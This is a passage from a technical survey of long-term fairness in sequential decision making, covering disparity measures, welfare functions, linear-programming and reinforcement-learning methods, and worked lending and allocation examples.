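When T is the end of the horizon, this is the final gap. Zhang and colleagues study the difference in qualification rates in the steady state, where the rates have stopped changing. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, also aim for fairness in the steady state. These measures suit programmes meant to remove an inherited disadvantage.

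Groups with the same average can still differ greatly. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a credit score of 600, while half of group 2 has 500 and half has 700. Both groups average 600, but a bank with a cut-off of 650 would approve nobody in group 1 and half of group 2. Hu, Lear and Zhang therefore compare whole distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of points people's scores would have to move for one group's distribution to match the other's. In this example, the distance is 100 points.

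A small distance between two groups' score distributions provably limits the disparity of any rule that ignores group membership and responds gradually to scores. If the chance of approval rises by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of credit score, and the distance is 50 points, the approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't cover strict cut-offs, because they aren't gradual. If the cut-off is 650 and one group's scores are all just below it while the other's are all just above, the approval rates are 0% and 100% even though the distance is close to zero.

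Hu, Lear and Zhang tested the method of Yu and colleagues in simulated lending and found the same conflict between fair decisions and equal credit scores that D'Amour and colleagues had found. The method kept the gap in approval rates below 0.1 among applicants who would repay, but the distance between the groups' credit scores grew over time.

A measure of the final state also leaves out how the population got there. Two policies might both close the gap after 20 years, one by gradual lending and the other by refusing one group for most of that time. A zero gap also doesn't mean that people are better off, as Mouzannar and colleagues showed. A steady state is useful as a target only if the population gets close to it before the economy or the applicants change.

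Some researchers measure the change in each group's qualifications instead of the final level. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) compares the groups' average expected gains in qualification and divides the difference into three causal components. Equal gains are a weaker goal than equal levels. If one group starts 100 points behind and both gain 20, the difference in gains is zero, but the first group is still 100 points behind.

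The time frame can also affect how much a decision-maker appears to lose by being fair. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) analysed a simplified model in which a decision-maker repeatedly selects people and thereby changes the population. Short-term fairness could cause the decision-maker substantial losses even when the groups were almost identical, but simple investment policies could eliminate long-term disparity with little loss.

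### How earlier papers fit these categories

Valdrighi and colleagues sort previous work into papers that minimise cumulative disparity and papers that use a discounted value of disparity. The papers' own definitions often don't match.

| Paper | Category given | What it compares | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Cumulative | Running totals, or approval rates among would-be repayers, checked at every step | Partly: no discounting, but no sum of gaps |
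| Lear and Zhang | Cumulative | Average expected gain in qualification | Partly: gains build up over time, but the measure is a difference in gains |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discounted | Qualification rates in the steady state | No |
| Rateike and colleagues | Discounted | Fairness in the steady state | No |
| Hu, Lear and Zhang | Discounted | Distributions of scores at a late step | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Discounted | Ratios of discounted totals | Mostly: discounted, but not a sum of gaps |

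Part of the confusion may arise because a model can discount the decision-maker's reward without discounting disparity, as Hu, Lear and Zhang do. Valdrighi and colleagues also put *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, in the discounted category. That paper's rule forbids an algorithm to prefer one action to another that has a higher long-term reward. As Hu, Lear and Zhang point out, the rule doesn't involve demographic groups.

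Return parity and the measure of Wen and colleagues would be clearer examples of discounting, but neither is in the list. Gohar and colleagues file both under "cumulative group fairness", so "cumulative" in this literature may or may not mean undiscounted. Their version of return parity also leaves out the absolute value, so read literally, it would allow group 0 to fall any distance behind group 1. Two papers' results are therefore comparable only if their formulas match, whatever the measures are called.

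### Welfare functions and guaranteed minimums

Every gap measure has the drawback that a decision-maker can satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off. A welfare function avoids this by scoring the benefits themselves, with extra weight on people who have less. Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, use a family called α-fairness. Each person or group with benefit u adds

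(u^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), or log u when α = 1

to the score. The parameter α sets the aversion to inequality. At α = 0 only the total matters. As α grows, the worst-off count for more, and in the limit only the smallest benefit matters. The table compares three hypothetical policies for two groups, with a higher score being better.

| Average benefits | Gap | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
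|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.80 | −1.31 | −2.44 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.39 | −2.00 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | −1.40 | −2.41 | −4.67 |

A gap measure ranks the last two policies equally, although both groups are worse off under the last one. The welfare score ranks the last policy lowest in every case. Of the first two policies, the unequal one scores higher when α is 0 or 1, and the equal one scores higher when α is 2.

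The generalized Gini works in a similar way. It sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest benefit. For two groups the score is

w × (lower benefit) + (1 − w) × (higher benefit), with w above ½

The first policy scores 0.54 with w = 0.6 and 0.45 with w = 0.75, while the second scores 0.50 in both cases. Their ranking reverses at w = ⅔.

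A welfare function still needs a rule for time. Si Salem and colleagues distinguish slot-fairness, which scores each step and averages the scores, from horizon-fairness, which averages each person's benefits and scores the result once. In their example, the controller picks one number x between 0 and some maximum, here 3. At odd steps the two participants receive 1 + x and 1 − x, and at even steps both receive 1 + x. With α = 1:

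- Slot-fairness leads to x = 0.5. The participants average 1.5 and 1.
- Horizon-fairness leads to x = 3. They average 4 and 1.

The horizon version doubles the total from 2.5 to 5 and leaves the second participant's average unchanged. But that participant now alternates between −2 and 4, which could be ruinous for someone without savings. The gap between the averages also grows from 0.5 to 3. α-fairness can permit this because nobody's average falls, but a limit on the gap would not. Si Salem and colleagues designed their method for computer networks, where servers tolerate delayed compensation better than households do.

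Welfare functions also require benefits to be comparable between groups, and α-fairness with α of 1 or more requires them to be positive. These conditions are harder to meet for loans or bail than for network traffic. Choosing α or w is a moral judgement, and the final score doesn't measure how far apart the groups are.

A guaranteed minimum is a simple standard for long-term fairness. *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2024) studies a decision-maker who can act on only a few of many changing processes at a time, such as a clinic with a few appointments for many patients. In the long run, the decision-maker must act on each process at least a fixed fraction of the time. This prevents permanent neglect but does not limit inequality above the minimum. If the minimum is 20%, one patient could be helped 20% of the time and another 90%.

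## Computing a fair policy from a model of the population

A decision-maker that knows the transition probabilities can work out the best fair policy before deciding about anyone. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021) do this with a linear program in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, the published version of their loan study. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such problems exactly, even with many thousands of unknowns.

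The lending problem doesn't have this form when the unknowns are the approval probabilities. The probability of approving someone this year affects which state they are in next year, so the return contains products of this year's and next year's probabilities.

### The linear program

Wen and colleagues avoid these products by changing the unknowns. Instead of the probability of each action, they solve for the occupancy measure λ(s, a), the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

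λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The decision-maker's average reward is then a plain weighted sum:

maximise Σ λ(s, a) R(s, a), over all states and actions

The shares can't be just any numbers, because people can only be in a state if they started there or moved there. Each state s′ therefore has a flow constraint:

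Σ λ(s′, a) over actions = (1 − γ)D(s′) + γ Σ λ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) over all states and actions

Here D(s′) is the share of people who start in s′. The left side is the time spent in s′, and the right side is the time that comes from starting in s′ or moving into it.

The last constraint limits disparity. If group z makes up a share p_z of the population, its average benefit is

ρ_z = (1 / p_z) × Σ λ(s, a) ρ(s, a), over the states of group z

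and parity requires |ρ₁ − ρ₂| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. This is linear because nobody changes groups, so p_z is a fixed number. Equality of opportunity works in the same way if the state also records whether a person was qualified at the start.

The solution gives the policy directly. In each state, the probability of an action is its share of the time spent there:

π(a | s) = λ(s, a) / Σ λ(s, a′) over all actions a′

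Wen and colleagues proved that if any fair policy exists, this one is the best of them. Because the state includes the applicant's group, the policy can give two applicants with the same repayment estimate different chances of a loan.

### An example with two kinds of applicant

Suppose majority applicants start in a high state, where each loan earns the bank 1. Minority applicants start in a low state, where each loan loses 0.5 on average but moves the borrower to the high state with probability 0.5. People in the high state stay there, and a refusal changes nothing.

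With γ = 0.9, lending to someone in the high state at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The value V of always lending to someone who starts in the low state satisfies

V = −0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

which gives V ≈ 7.27. The bank does best by lending to everyone, so both groups receive loans at the same rate and the parity constraint costs nothing.

With γ = 0.3, later profits count for much less. The high state is worth only 1.43, and the same calculation gives V ≈ −0.34. The bank now prefers to refuse minority applicants forever, so parity costs it money. Its preference changes at γ = 0.5, where lending from the low state breaks even.

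The table shows the solution of the linear program for γ = 0.3 when the groups are the same size. Majority applicants always get a loan. The first three rows divide up the minority applicants' discounted time.

| | No limit on disparity | Tolerance 0.2 | Tolerance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low state, approved | 0 | 0.659 | 0.824 |
| Low state, refused | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| High state, approved | 0 | 0.141 | 0.176 |
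| Chance of a loan in the low state | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Disparity in loans | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bank's average profit | 0.500 | 0.406 | 0.382 |

Full parity costs the bank 24% of its profit here. The bank achieves parity by lending more to the minority only because the majority is large enough to keep lending profitable overall. If minority applicants made up more than about 81% of the population, the most profitable way to achieve exact parity would be to lend to nobody.

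### Why the best fair policy may randomise

In the middle column, the bank approves people in the low state with 77% probability. If it could not randomise, its best policy within the tolerance would be to lend to everyone, which earns 0.382 instead of 0.406.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but under a fairness constraint the optimal policy may have to. The linear program shows why. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than binding constraints, not counting the constraints that keep the unknowns from being negative. There is one flow constraint per state, which allows one action in each state. The parity constraint allows one more positive unknown, so the bank may mix two actions in one state.

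A policy sometimes has to randomise to be fair. Wen and colleagues construct a case with γ = 0.5 in which the majority's average benefit is 0.5 regardless of the policy. A single decision sends each minority member either to a permanent state with no benefit or to one with a benefit of 2 per step, so their average benefit is 0 or 1. Making the same decision for every minority member therefore leaves a gap of 0.5 between the groups. Deciding by coin toss closes the gap, but only on average, because people with identical records end up in permanently different states.

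If both permanent states give no benefit, no policy can bring the gap below 0.5, so the linear program has no solution for any smaller tolerance. The decision-maker has to accept a gap of at least 0.5 or find an action that changes what happens to the minority.

### Searching when there are too many states

The linear program requires a list of every state. In the loan model of Wen and colleagues, this list is infinite because an applicant's record of repayments and defaults can grow without limit. The list also becomes very long when a decision covers several people at once. If a bank considers ten applicants together, each in one of 20 states, there are about 10 trillion combinations.

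For these problems, Wen and colleagues use constrained cross-entropy, a search method that Wen and Topcu had developed in 2018 for safe reinforcement learning. It describes a policy by a list of adjustable numbers, such as the weights in a scoring formula, and keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over them. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidate policies from the distribution.
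2. Simulate each one many times to estimate the bank's return and the disparity.
3. Select a fixed number of candidates. If enough of them meet the disparity limit, select the most profitable of those. Otherwise, select the ones with the smallest disparity, whatever they earn.
4. Shift the distribution towards the selected candidates, giving more weight to those with higher returns.

Suppose the bank keeps two out of five candidate policies, the limit is 0.09, and the disparities are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Only the first policy meets the limit, so the bank keeps it and the one with the next-lowest disparity, 0.12. If four candidates meet the limit in a later round, the bank keeps the two of those four that earn the most. The search therefore moves first towards fair policies and then towards profitable ones.

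At the end, the method draws one policy and tests it in simulation against a limit slightly stricter than the real tolerance, to allow for error. If the policy fails, the method returns nothing. Wen and colleagues proved that a policy that passes is fair with high probability, given enough simulated runs. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. They have no such guarantee that the policy earns the highest possible profit, because the search can settle on one that is only better than similar policies.

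### What the loan simulation found

Wen and colleagues compared this search with three other policies on their loan model, with a tolerance of 0.1. The first was race-blind and had no fairness constraint. The second did not account for dynamics, so it had to be fair only for the initial population. The third, a conservative policy, was designed to stay fair however the population might change. The only way to guarantee equal lending in that case is to give every applicant the same chance of a loan, whatever their record.

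| Policy | Bank's reward, demographic parity | Disparity | Bank's reward, equality of opportunity | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Ignoring dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| With dynamics | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Reducing the disparity in lending from 0.42 to 0.10 lowered the bank's reward by only 0.3%. Most of the improvement came from having any fairness constraint, although Wen and colleagues conclude that accounting for dynamics is important. The policy that ignored dynamics removed 0.28 of the 0.42. Modelling dynamics removed another 0.04 under demographic parity and 0.01 under equality of opportunity.

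Those last differences depend on how strongly decisions change people in the model, so a larger penalty for refusals could make dynamics matter more. The conservative policy lost only 4% partly because the interest rate made the average applicant profitable, so lending without looking at records still made money. A bank that loses money on its average applicant would lose much more by providing the same guarantee.

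### Learning the transitions first

All of this assumes that the bank knows how its decisions change people. For cases where it doesn't, Wen and colleagues propose explore-then-commit. The bank makes every decision about an initial group of applicants by coin toss and estimates the transition probabilities from the results. It then solves the linear program with these estimates and uses the resulting policy for everyone else.

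The coin toss is fair by this measure because it gives everyone the same chance of a loan. To allow for errors in the estimates, the bank solves the program with half the real tolerance. The resulting policy meets the real tolerance with high probability.

Regret is the total reward the bank loses, compared with the best fair policy, because it has to learn. For N applicants, regret grows in proportion to N^(2/3). Exploring on N₀ applicants loses reward in proportion to N₀. The resulting estimates have errors of about 1/√N₀, which lose the bank about N/√N₀ over the remaining applicants. The sum of these two losses is smallest when N₀ is proportional to N^(2/3). Going from a thousand applicants to a million multiplies the regret by 100, so the loss per applicant falls by a factor of ten.

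This comparison is lenient, because the benchmark policy has to stay within a quarter of the tolerance. The guarantee also requires a huge amount of exploration. With four states, two actions, two decisions per applicant, rewards of at most 1 and an error allowance of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires more than two billion applicants for 95% confidence, even if every combination of state and action comes up at least 10% of the time under the coin toss. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, but the theory doesn't give a number. During this exploration, the bank would refuse people who would repay and lend to people who are likely to default.

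### Staying fair while learning

Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this method updates the policy only once, and that acting at random isn't always fair, for instance when the benefit is a higher credit score. They also let the groups respond differently to decisions. In their lending simulation, a refusal can lower the score of applicants in the disadvantaged group but never affects the other group.

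The method starts from a policy that the bank already knows to be fair, with room to spare. It updates its estimates after every episode, which here is one applicant's whole series of loan applications. Each estimate has a margin of error that shrinks as data accumulate. Before using a new policy, the bank compares an optimistic estimate of one group's return with a pessimistic estimate of the other's, then does the same with the groups swapped. It may use the policy only if both differences are within the tolerance.

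Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and a policy seems to give loans to 60% of group 1, plus or minus 3 points, and 55% of group 2, plus or minus 4 points. The estimated gap is 0.05, but the true gap could be as large as 0.63 − 0.51 = 0.12, so the bank can't use this policy yet. Once both margins shrink to 2 points, the largest plausible gap is 0.62 − 0.53 = 0.09, and the bank can use it.

The bank picks the available policy with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. The optimism makes it try promising policies that it knows little about. If the data are too poor to confirm even the starting policy, the bank keeps using that policy and collects more data.

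Satija and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy used during learning is fair. They also proved that the main term of the regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, N, an improvement on N^(2/3). The fairness guarantee covers expected returns under each policy, so the number of loans each group actually receives can still differ by chance.

In tests, the method had almost no violations whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact had very low regret but many violations. With the first method, the bank therefore gives up some profit during learning to stay within the limit.

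The method's main weakness is that it needs a fair starting policy. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but without it nobody could guarantee fairness in the first episode. For lending, they suggest giving a loan to everyone who applies. That policy has no disparity in loans, but it could be very expensive for the bank, and it lowers the scores of borrowers who default.

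The room to spare also affects how long the bank must use the starting policy. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach to a decision-maker with several tasks, such as offering both loans and credit cards. The paper's upper limit on the number of episodes using the starting policy grows in proportion to the number of tasks and to the square of the number of groups. When the room to spare is less than 1, halving it quadruples the limit.

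For large state spaces, Satija and colleagues adapted proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. They change one group's policy at a time and estimate how far each change could widen the gap. The guarantee is then only approximate. They tested the method on simulated robots with different bodies instead of people.

In another of their examples, limiting the gap between two groups makes the better-off group worse off. Both groups have to cross a grid to reach a goal. One moves reliably, while the other often slips off course and takes longer. Under the limit, the reliable group takes a slightly longer route so that both groups need a similar amount of time.

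### Guaranteeing a minimum instead

Setting a minimum for each group avoids that problem, because making one group worse off doesn't help another reach its minimum. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) applies this idea to many groups that may overlap, such as women, older people and older women. It treats the problem as a repeated game between a learner, which computes the best policy for the current rewards, and a regulator, which estimates how each group fares and responds to any shortfall.

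In one experiment, the learner could get the highest average reward, up to 0.3, by staying permanently in places that benefited a single group. Requiring a minimum reward of 0.04 for each group ruled this out. As the minimum rose, the total reward fell and the groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal.

The guarantee can also apply to individuals. In *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, for example, a clinic can see at most B patients per step, and each patient is guaranteed a minimum rate of visits. Researchers call this a restless bandit because each patient's health changes whether or not the clinic sees them.

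These minimums use up capacity. If a clinic has ten patients and two appointments a week, a 20% minimum for everyone uses every appointment, so the clinic can't choose how often to see each patient. A 10% minimum leaves half the appointments for the patients who would benefit most.

Solving the exact problem is impractical, because the state has to describe all the patients together. With three possible conditions each, 100 patients have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Wang, Xiong and Li's algorithm, Fair-UCRL, gets around this in three steps:

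1. It relaxes the limit on appointments, so that the clinic has to respect it only on average. Each patient then has a separate occupancy measure, and only the shared budget connects them.
2. It solves a linear program for these measures. Since the transitions are unknown, the program may also choose the most favourable ones that are consistent with the data.
3. It gives each patient a score, which is the share of time that the solution would treat someone in their present condition. The clinic sees the B patients with the highest scores, so it never exceeds its real capacity.

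Fair-UCRL ranks people by this score, which is the same ratio that Wen and colleagues turn into a probability to get their policy.

Wang, Xiong and Li proved that both the lost reward and each patient's shortfall from the minimum grow roughly with the square root of time. Leaving constants aside, a patient might be 100 appointments short of the minimum after 10,000 steps, or 1% of the steps. Unlike Satija and colleagues' method, Fair-UCRL therefore allows some unfairness while it learns, although the paper also describes a variant without violations. The minimum is a long-run average, so a patient can still wait a long time for an appointment.

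### Choosing the steady state and working backwards

Learning by trial and error requires a decision-maker to try one policy after another on real people. In *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike and colleagues first estimate from data how decisions change people. They then describe the population they want in the long run and solve for one fixed policy that leads to it.

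Under a fixed policy, each group's credit scores follow a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no actions left to choose. The distribution μ of scores is in a steady state when

μ(k) = Σ μ(x) P(k | x), over all scores x

Here P(k | x) is the chance of moving from score x to score k, and it depends on the policy. A bank might maximise its profit in the steady state while requiring that both groups have the same distribution of scores. A non-profit lender might instead maximise a social goal while requiring that it doesn't run out of money.

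The policy must also bring the population to that state from any starting point. Rateike and colleagues ensure this with two further conditions:

- People must be able to get from any score to any other, possibly in several steps. This fails if the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and refusals leave scores unchanged, because those people can never move up.
- Scores must not move in a fixed cycle. If everyone alternated between two scores, the distribution would never settle. It is enough that people at every score have some chance of staying where they are.

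A hypothetical case with two scores shows how this works. A loan moves a low scorer up with probability 0.5 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. High scorers in both groups fall back with probability 0.2, and low scorers without a loan stay low. The steady-state share of high scorers is

chance of moving up / (chance of moving up + chance of falling back)

If the bank lends to every low scorer, the share of high scorers settles at 0.5/0.7 = 71% in group 1 and 0.3/0.5 = 60% in group 2. No policy can raise group 2's share above 60%. To equalize the groups at that level, the bank must lend to only 60% of group 1's low scorers, which reduces their chance of becoming high scorers from 0.5 to 0.3.

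Rateike and colleagues describe the problem as linear when the number of scores is finite, but this depends on the choice of unknowns. The steady-state share is a ratio, so it isn't linear in the chance of a loan. Profit and the equal-scores condition are linear if the unknowns are instead the long-run shares of time spent at each score with each decision, much as in Wen and colleagues' program.

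How quickly the gap between the groups closes depends on how often people move between low and high scores. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 start with high scores, the gap of 60 percentage points falls to 30 after one round, 15 after two and 7.5 after three. If people moved up and down a tenth as often, it would take about 14 rounds to halve the gap. Because the groups respond differently to loans, the bank has to keep refusing 40% of low scorers in group 1 and none in group 2 even after the gap has closed, or it will open again.

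## Learning a fair policy with Q-learning and related methods

The methods of Wen and colleagues and of Rateike and colleagues need an estimate of how decisions change people before they can compute a policy. Q-learning skips that step. It keeps an estimate of the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state and corrects it after every decision:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

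The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

In the two-year lending example, one applicant has a 78% chance of repaying, and a second loan is worth $50 to the bank if the applicant repays the first. The estimate starts at zero, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. If the applicant repays, the bracketed term is 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145, and the estimate rises to $14.50. If the applicant defaults, the term is −400, and the estimate falls to −$40. Over many such applicants, with a shrinking learning rate, the estimate settles at 0.78 × 145 − 0.22 × 400 = $25.10. The earlier calculation gave the same value but used probabilities that Q-learning doesn't require.

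When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the values instead. Gajane and colleagues describe how Atwood and colleagues trained one to allocate vaccines, with a reward that fell by one for each new infection. That goal suits Q-learning because it is a simple sum over people, but the gap between two groups is harder to handle.

### Why a limit on the gap does not fit

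Suppose a bank approves 50% of group 1. One more loan to group 1 narrows the gap if the bank approves 60% of group 2, but widens it if the bank approves 40%. The best decision about one person therefore depends on how the bank treats everyone else, and a single value for "approve" in that person's state can't reflect this.

Chi and colleagues tried constrained policy optimization, an existing method for limiting a return, on a recommender system, but training never converged. They suspect that the method needs a constraint that depends only on the state and action, whereas the gap between their groups kept changing.

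Adding a fixed penalty for disparity to the reward does not always let Q-learning find the best policy within a given tolerance. In the earlier example with a low and a high state and γ = 0.3, the bank could add a bonus to every minority loan and subtract the same amount from every majority loan. With a bonus below about 0.235, Q-learning leads the bank to refuse everyone in the low state. With a larger bonus, the bank approves everyone. The best policy within a tolerance of 0.2 approves 77% of those in the low state, but no bonus produces that policy, because Q-learning always picks the action with the highest value. At the threshold, the two actions tie, and their values don't determine what share to approve.

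### Comparing actions within one state

Fairness can be defined without comparing groups. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) forbids a learner to choose one action with a higher probability than another unless the first action's long-term value is higher. This value is Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a once in state s and then following the optimal policy. In hiring, an action might be recruiting from a particular pool of applicants.

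There is always an optimal policy that is fair in this sense. An optimal policy never favours a worse action, because it only uses actions with the highest Q*. If two pools are equally good, a firm that always recruits from the same one breaks the fairness rule, but choosing between them with equal probability is also optimal and obeys the rule.

Fairness slows learning, because the firm has to choose all actions equally often until it is confident that one is better. Jabbari and colleagues show how slow this can be with a chain of states. In each state, one action moves the firm a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. The firm can't know whether moving forward is better until it reaches the end, so until then it has to choose between the two actions with equal probability at every step.

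With 21 states, the firm needs 20 heads in a row, which takes about 2.1 million tosses on average. A firm that could explore freely would need only 20 steps. In general, with k actions and n states, a fair learner can need about kⁿ steps to get close to the optimal policy. Allowing small differences between the probabilities doesn't help much, because the time still grows exponentially with the number of states.

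Learning becomes faster if the firm may also favour an action that is only slightly worse. Jabbari and colleagues designed the algorithm Fair-E³ for this version. In an unfamiliar state, it acts at random for a fixed number of steps and records the results. Once it can estimate every action's value there, it rules out the clearly worse ones. It then uses the remaining actions either to reach other unfamiliar states or to collect reward.

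The time Fair-E³ needs is polynomial in the number of states but grows with k^(1/(1 − γ)). With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues proved that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable under their relaxed rule. This is a serious drawback for long-term fairness, which requires a decision-maker to give weight to the distant future. The guarantee also requires fairly few states and assumes that the starting state makes no difference in the long run.

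Later methods avoid this lower bound by using a different constraint. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* limits the gap between the groups' returns instead of restricting every choice, so the learner can try promising actions more often than others. The method's regret bound is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, but it needs a fair policy to start from.

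Jabbari and colleagues' rule also gives disadvantaged groups little protection. Q* measures the firm's reward, so if past discrimination has left one pool less productive, the rule allows the firm to avoid that pool forever. They point out that a firm could also favour group A whenever A is better and choose at random whenever B is better. Jabbari and Wang later studied gaps between groups instead.

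### Leading both groups through similar states

Chi and colleagues also compare groups, but they look for something that a learner can change more easily than the gap in returns. Their upper bound on that gap depends on the states each group visits. When the groups share one reward function and one policy, differences in those states are the only possible source of a gap.

Their algorithm extends a DQN. Each group has its own network that converts a person's state into numerical features, and a shared Q-network estimates action values from those features. Training alternates between ordinary Q-learning and an alignment step. The latter measures how far apart the two groups' features are, using either the 1-Wasserstein distance or maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarity within groups with similarity between them. It then adjusts only the network of the group with the higher return,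 to avoid harming the group with the lower return.

The upper limit applies to the states that people visit, not to the features. Even if two groups have matching features, one could still receive worse recommendations. The evidence for the algorithm therefore comes mainly from experiments.

Chi and colleagues built simulated users from about a million film ratings and about a million book ratings. Each user received 32 recommendations, and the reward was the user's rating. They compared users by gender and age for films and by age for books. In all three comparisons, more frequent alignment reduced the gap in returns but also lowered the overall return. The method assumes that the groups' reward functions are roughly the same. If one group rated every available book lower than the other, leading both groups through similar states could not close the gap.

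Aligning the states themselves would make the groups do about equally well on other rewards that they share, which limiting the gap in a single return doesn't ensure. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* tested the earlier method of Satija and colleagues on two groups that swim along a river with seven positions. The method learned a policy that kept the gap small when the reward was for reaching the far end, but the same policy produced a significant gap when the reward was for swimming past the third position.

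Some work calls the goal of equal returns "return parity", while *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) calls it "demographic parity".

### Adding past decisions to the state

Whether a decision is fair can also depend on who benefited from earlier ones. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) imagine sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. Another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, country B gets nothing for the first two months.

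They therefore distinguish four ways to check fairness: only at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever a given event occurs, such as the delivery of another million vaccines.

In a small Q-learning example, Alice and Bob are waiting at a bakery that makes one doughnut per round for four rounds. After each round, the score is log(Alice's total + 1) + log(Bob's total + 1), which rewards both a larger total and a more equal division.

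| Round | Totals if they alternate (Alice, Bob) | Score | Totals if Alice gets the first two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | 1, 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1.39 | 2, 0 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 1.79 | 2, 1 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 2.20 | 2, 2 | 2.20 |
| Sum of scores | | 6.07 | | 5.78 |

The two plans are equally fair at the end, but alternating is fairer if every round counts.

Ordinary Q-learning can't learn to alternate here, because every round has the same state, two people and one doughnut. In the last round, giving the doughnut to Bob scores 2.20 if Alice is ahead by 2 to 1, but only 2.08 if Bob is ahead. Without a record of the totals, the learner treats these cases as the same state. Alamdari and colleagues add this record, which they call memory, to the state. Each action then has a definite value, and standard Q-learning works.

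The drawback is a much larger table of values. The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, compensates by using each experience many times. When Alice gets a doughnut with the totals at 2 and 1, the algorithm also calculates what the same decision would have scored with totals of 1 and 1, 0 and 3, and so on. It can do this because it has the rules for updating the memory and calculating the score.

This shortcut assumes that the memory affects only fairness. If an earlier loan also changes a borrower's chance of repaying the next one, the ordinary state has to include that effect.

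Alamdari and colleagues proved that the tabular version of FairQCM converges to the optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every combination of state and memory and its learning rates shrink suitably. The proof requires a finite memory. They also proved that a finite memory is enough only if a machine with a fixed number of internal states could work out everyone's standing from the history. Such a machine can track who got the most recent doughnut, but not totals that grow without limit. Totals are still usable in practice if the process stops after a known number of rounds.

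The experiments used a DQN version of FairQCM. One simulation involved handing out doughnuts to five customers who were not always at the counter, so a doughnut for an absent customer was wasted. In another, based on the lending model of Liu and colleagues, a bank tried to give two groups the same number of loans while earning a 10% profit. FairQCM achieved the highest fairness scores among the learning methods in both simulations, and every method in the lending test reached the profit target. Both simulations were short, with 100 rounds for the doughnuts and 40 for the loans.

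### How much of the past to keep

Long horizons turned out to be a problem for perfect memory. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting the memory fade:

new memory = γₚ × old memory + latest benefit

Here γₚ is a discount factor for the past. If nobody can gain more than 1 per round, a person's discounted total never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ), or 100 at γₚ = 0.99. An undiscounted total could reach 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. If totals are recorded to the nearest 0.1, the undiscounted total has about 100,000 possible values per person, compared with about 1,000 for the discounted one.

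They tested this with two items per round and ten people, two of whom always had a high need for the items. A learner with perfect memory shared the items well over horizons of up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it was no fairer than a learner with no memory. A learner with fading memory succeeded at every horizon they tried. They trained the learners with PPO, but the number of states grows the same way with Q-learning.

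Fading memory also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and gets one item in each, then Bob joins. Each item now goes to the person with the lower remembered total. With perfect memory, Bob gets the next ten items. With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's remembered total is 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he gets five items before it is her turn again.

This seems reasonable if Bob simply arrived late, but if someone had unfairly kept him out, it would cancel half of what he was owed. Kumar and Yeoh say that perfect memory is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities matters.

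### Leaving the comparison to a central allocator

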